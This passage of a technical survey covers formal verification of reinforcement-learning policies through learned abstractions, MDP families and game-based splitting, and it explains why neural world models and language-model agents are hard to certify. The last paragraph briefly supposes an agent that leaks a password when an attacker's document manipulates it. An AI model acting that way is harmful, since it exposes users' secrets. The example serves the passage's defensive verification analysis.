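A neural network can learn how to group states, so the grid need not be chosen in advance. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, start with a policy trained by reinforcement learning in an unknown environment with continuous states. They run the policy, record the transitions, and use them to train an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input. The autoencoder maps each state to a short string of bits, called a latent state, and learns the probabilities of moving between latent states. The training also produces a distilled policy, a simpler version of the original that takes only the latent state as input. The result is a finite MDP that a tool such as PRISM or Storm can check.

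The encoding reserves some bits for labels such as "failed", so no latent state represents both failed and non-failed states. The soundness theorem for the game similarly requires that no abstract state contain both target and non-target states.

The latent model has no second player. Delgrange and colleagues instead bound the difference between the model and the environment. Let *L* be the average distance between the predicted and the real distribution over next latent states, taken over the states and actions that the distilled policy produces. For the discounted probability of reaching a target, the average difference between the environment and the model is at most

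$$\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor γ below 1, reaching the target after *t* steps counts as $\gamma^t$ instead of 1. The bound is the discounted counterpart of the *H*-step formula. With γ = 0.99 and *L* = 0.001, it is 0.099, close to the 0.095 for 100 steps. With *L* = 0.01, it is 0.99, which is almost uninformative. Discounting also understates late failures, since a failure after 100 steps counts as only 0.37.

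Because *L* is an average over the states that the policy visits, a rarely visited state can have a poor model. The bound for two particular states with the same latent state contains the factor

$$\frac{1}{\xi(s_1)} + \frac{1}{\xi(s_2)},$$

where ξ(*s*) is the share of time that the policy spends in *s*. If it spends a thousandth of its time in each, the factor is 2,000, and the bound of 0.099 becomes 198. For safety this is a serious weakness, because dangerous states are usually rare under a well-trained policy.

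The verifier can estimate an upper limit on *L* from recorded steps. For each step, it subtracts from 1 the probability that the model gave to the latent state that actually followed, then averages the results. About 22,000 steps place this average within 0.01 of its expected value with 95 per cent confidence, however large the model is. But the upper limit can be much higher than *L* itself. Even a perfect model of a2's "try" gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, because it cannot predict a random outcome. If every step were this random, the certified bound for γ = 0.99 would be about 32 even though the true difference was 0. The certificate is therefore informative only if the moves between latent states are nearly deterministic.

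Training was also difficult because autoencoders tend to collapse, mapping almost all states to the same few bit strings. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, training with uniformly drawn samples ended with only two latent states. The 2021 method avoided this by replaying poorly represented transitions more often.

*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) presents a successor to this method that trains the model to reduce the distance in the bound directly, rather than a substitute for it. The new method needs none of the earlier precautions against collapse, distils policies up to ten times faster and generally gives better models. The experiments included checks of the time until a failure. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites both methods.

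Both certificates apply to the distilled policy, not to the original network, so a user who wants the guarantee has to deploy the distilled policy. Delgrange and colleagues report that it recovers the original's performance and sometimes exceeds it.

### Many possible environments at once

An uncertain environment can also be modelled as a set of candidate MDPs. In *Policies Grow on Trees* (2024), Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues study families of MDPs with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. In their example, a robot brings coffee to a desk in a room with a chair, and each possible position of the chair gives one MDP. The robot scans the room when it enters, so it can use a different policy for each position. With millions of MDPs, computing a policy for each one takes too long.

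Their game does not merge any states. It merges environments. In each state the MDP player picks an action, and the opponent then picks the member of the family in which the action takes effect. Suppose that the robot has to succeed with probability at least λ. The method handles a family as follows:

1. It solves the game. If the value is at least λ, the MDP player's strategy is a single policy that works in every member, and the family is finished.
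2. Otherwise it lets the two players cooperate. If even their joint maximum is below λ, no member has a successful policy, and the family is finished.
3. Otherwise it splits the family in two and treats each part in the same way.

The result is a tree whose leaves are subfamilies, each with one policy or a proof that none exists. The method ends after at most as many splits as there are members.

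The opponent has too much power because it can switch to another member of the family at every step. If a desk is in one of two rooms, a robot that visits both always finds it, but in the game the opponent puts the desk in whichever room the robot is not in, so the value is 0. Splitting the family into single members removes the opponent's choice. The same happens in the example with *p* and 1 − *p*. If the family has one member for each of *p* = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the opponent can still reach 0.16 by switching between members, and splitting restores the true minimum of 0.24. Splitting a family can therefore recover links between errors that separate intervals lose permanently.

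The experiments had a limit of two hours and 16 gigabytes of memory. The last column compares the method with solving every MDP separately. For the first three rows, Andriushchenko and colleagues extrapolated the time that solving them separately would take.

| Benchmark | MDPs in the family | States | Time (seconds) | Policies found | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dodge-3 | 94 million | about 100,000 | 1,453 | 246 | 1,129 |
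| obs-10-9 | about 400 million | about 1,000 | 275 | 2,672 | 1,166 |
| rov-1000 | about 4 million | about 20,000 | 1,441 | 1,274 | 51 |
| virus | about 70,000 | about 2,000 | 413 | 515 | 0.7 |
| rocks-6-4 | about 7,000 | about 3,000 | 108 | 2,238 | 0.2 |

On dodge-3, solving the MDPs one by one covered only 3.7 per cent of the family in 24 hours. In the rocks-6-4 benchmark, a robot has to deliver coffee to four desks in unknown positions, and one policy, which visits every cell, works for the whole family. Because of the opponent's freedom, solving the game does not produce this policy for any subfamily with more than one member, so the method splits the family almost completely and is five times slower than checking each MDP.

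Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried replacing the opponent with a random choice among the family's members at each step. The resulting MDP is faster to solve, but its policies worked in far fewer environments, and the method timed out on several large families.

These certificates require the true environment to be in the family. They also require the agent to know which subfamily its environment belongs to, as the robot does after scanning the room. If it cannot find out, one policy has to work for all members. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-complete, even when policies have no memory and the family is given as an explicit list. An agent with memory might do better by working out the environment from what it observes, but then the problem is closely related to solving a partially observed MDP.

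### Neural world models and language-model agents

A neural world model is a network trained to predict an agent's next observation from its past observations and its actions. Such a model could in principle replace the hand-written environment, but none of the experiments above involves a large one. The first obstacle to using one is constructing the game.

A world model has no guarded commands to turn into formulas, only the arithmetic of its layers. One could encode this arithmetic as a formula for a solver, as Vinzent and colleagues did for policies, but that was slow even for small networks that only chose an action. A formula for a world model would also have to describe the probabilities of all the next states.

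Choosing how to group states is just as difficult. A program's variables suggest predicates, but a world model that works on camera images represents the situation as a long list of numbers, none of which has to correspond to a distance or a collision. The learned encoders of Delgrange and colleagues create groups without predicates, but they assume that someone can already label each state as safe or failed. A grid would have too many regions. With 30 cells per axis, the planar robot's four variables give 810,000 regions, while 32 variables would give more than 10<sup>47</sup>.

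The error formula is also useful only when images are grouped. Two models that predict the same scene in slightly different shades of grey may put almost all their probability on different images, so their distance is close to 1 even though the difference does not matter for safety. The distance can be small only between distributions over groups, such as "collision" and "no collision". Measuring this distance requires a bound that holds for every image in a group, and the interval method relied on a small known Lipschitz constant to get one.

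Language-model agents are also hard to check because their next action depends on the whole text so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible texts of ten tokens. The agents' environment, which may consist of websites, files and people, rarely has a model. The earlier check of a language model as a policy avoided both problems by using a small, hand-written environment without memory.

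An engineer could instead define a few coarse states by hand, such as "has read an outside document" and "has sent an email", and estimate the probabilities between them from logs. The game would be small, but its intervals would have the same fault as the one around 0.74 for a2 and a3. Suppose an agent leaks a password in 1 of 1,000 logged steps after reading a document, but an attacker's document causes a leak half the time. The logged frequency then greatly underestimates the risk when someone sends only such documents. A sound interval has to cover the worst document in the group, and no Lipschitz constant limits how much an agent's behaviour can change when a few words change.
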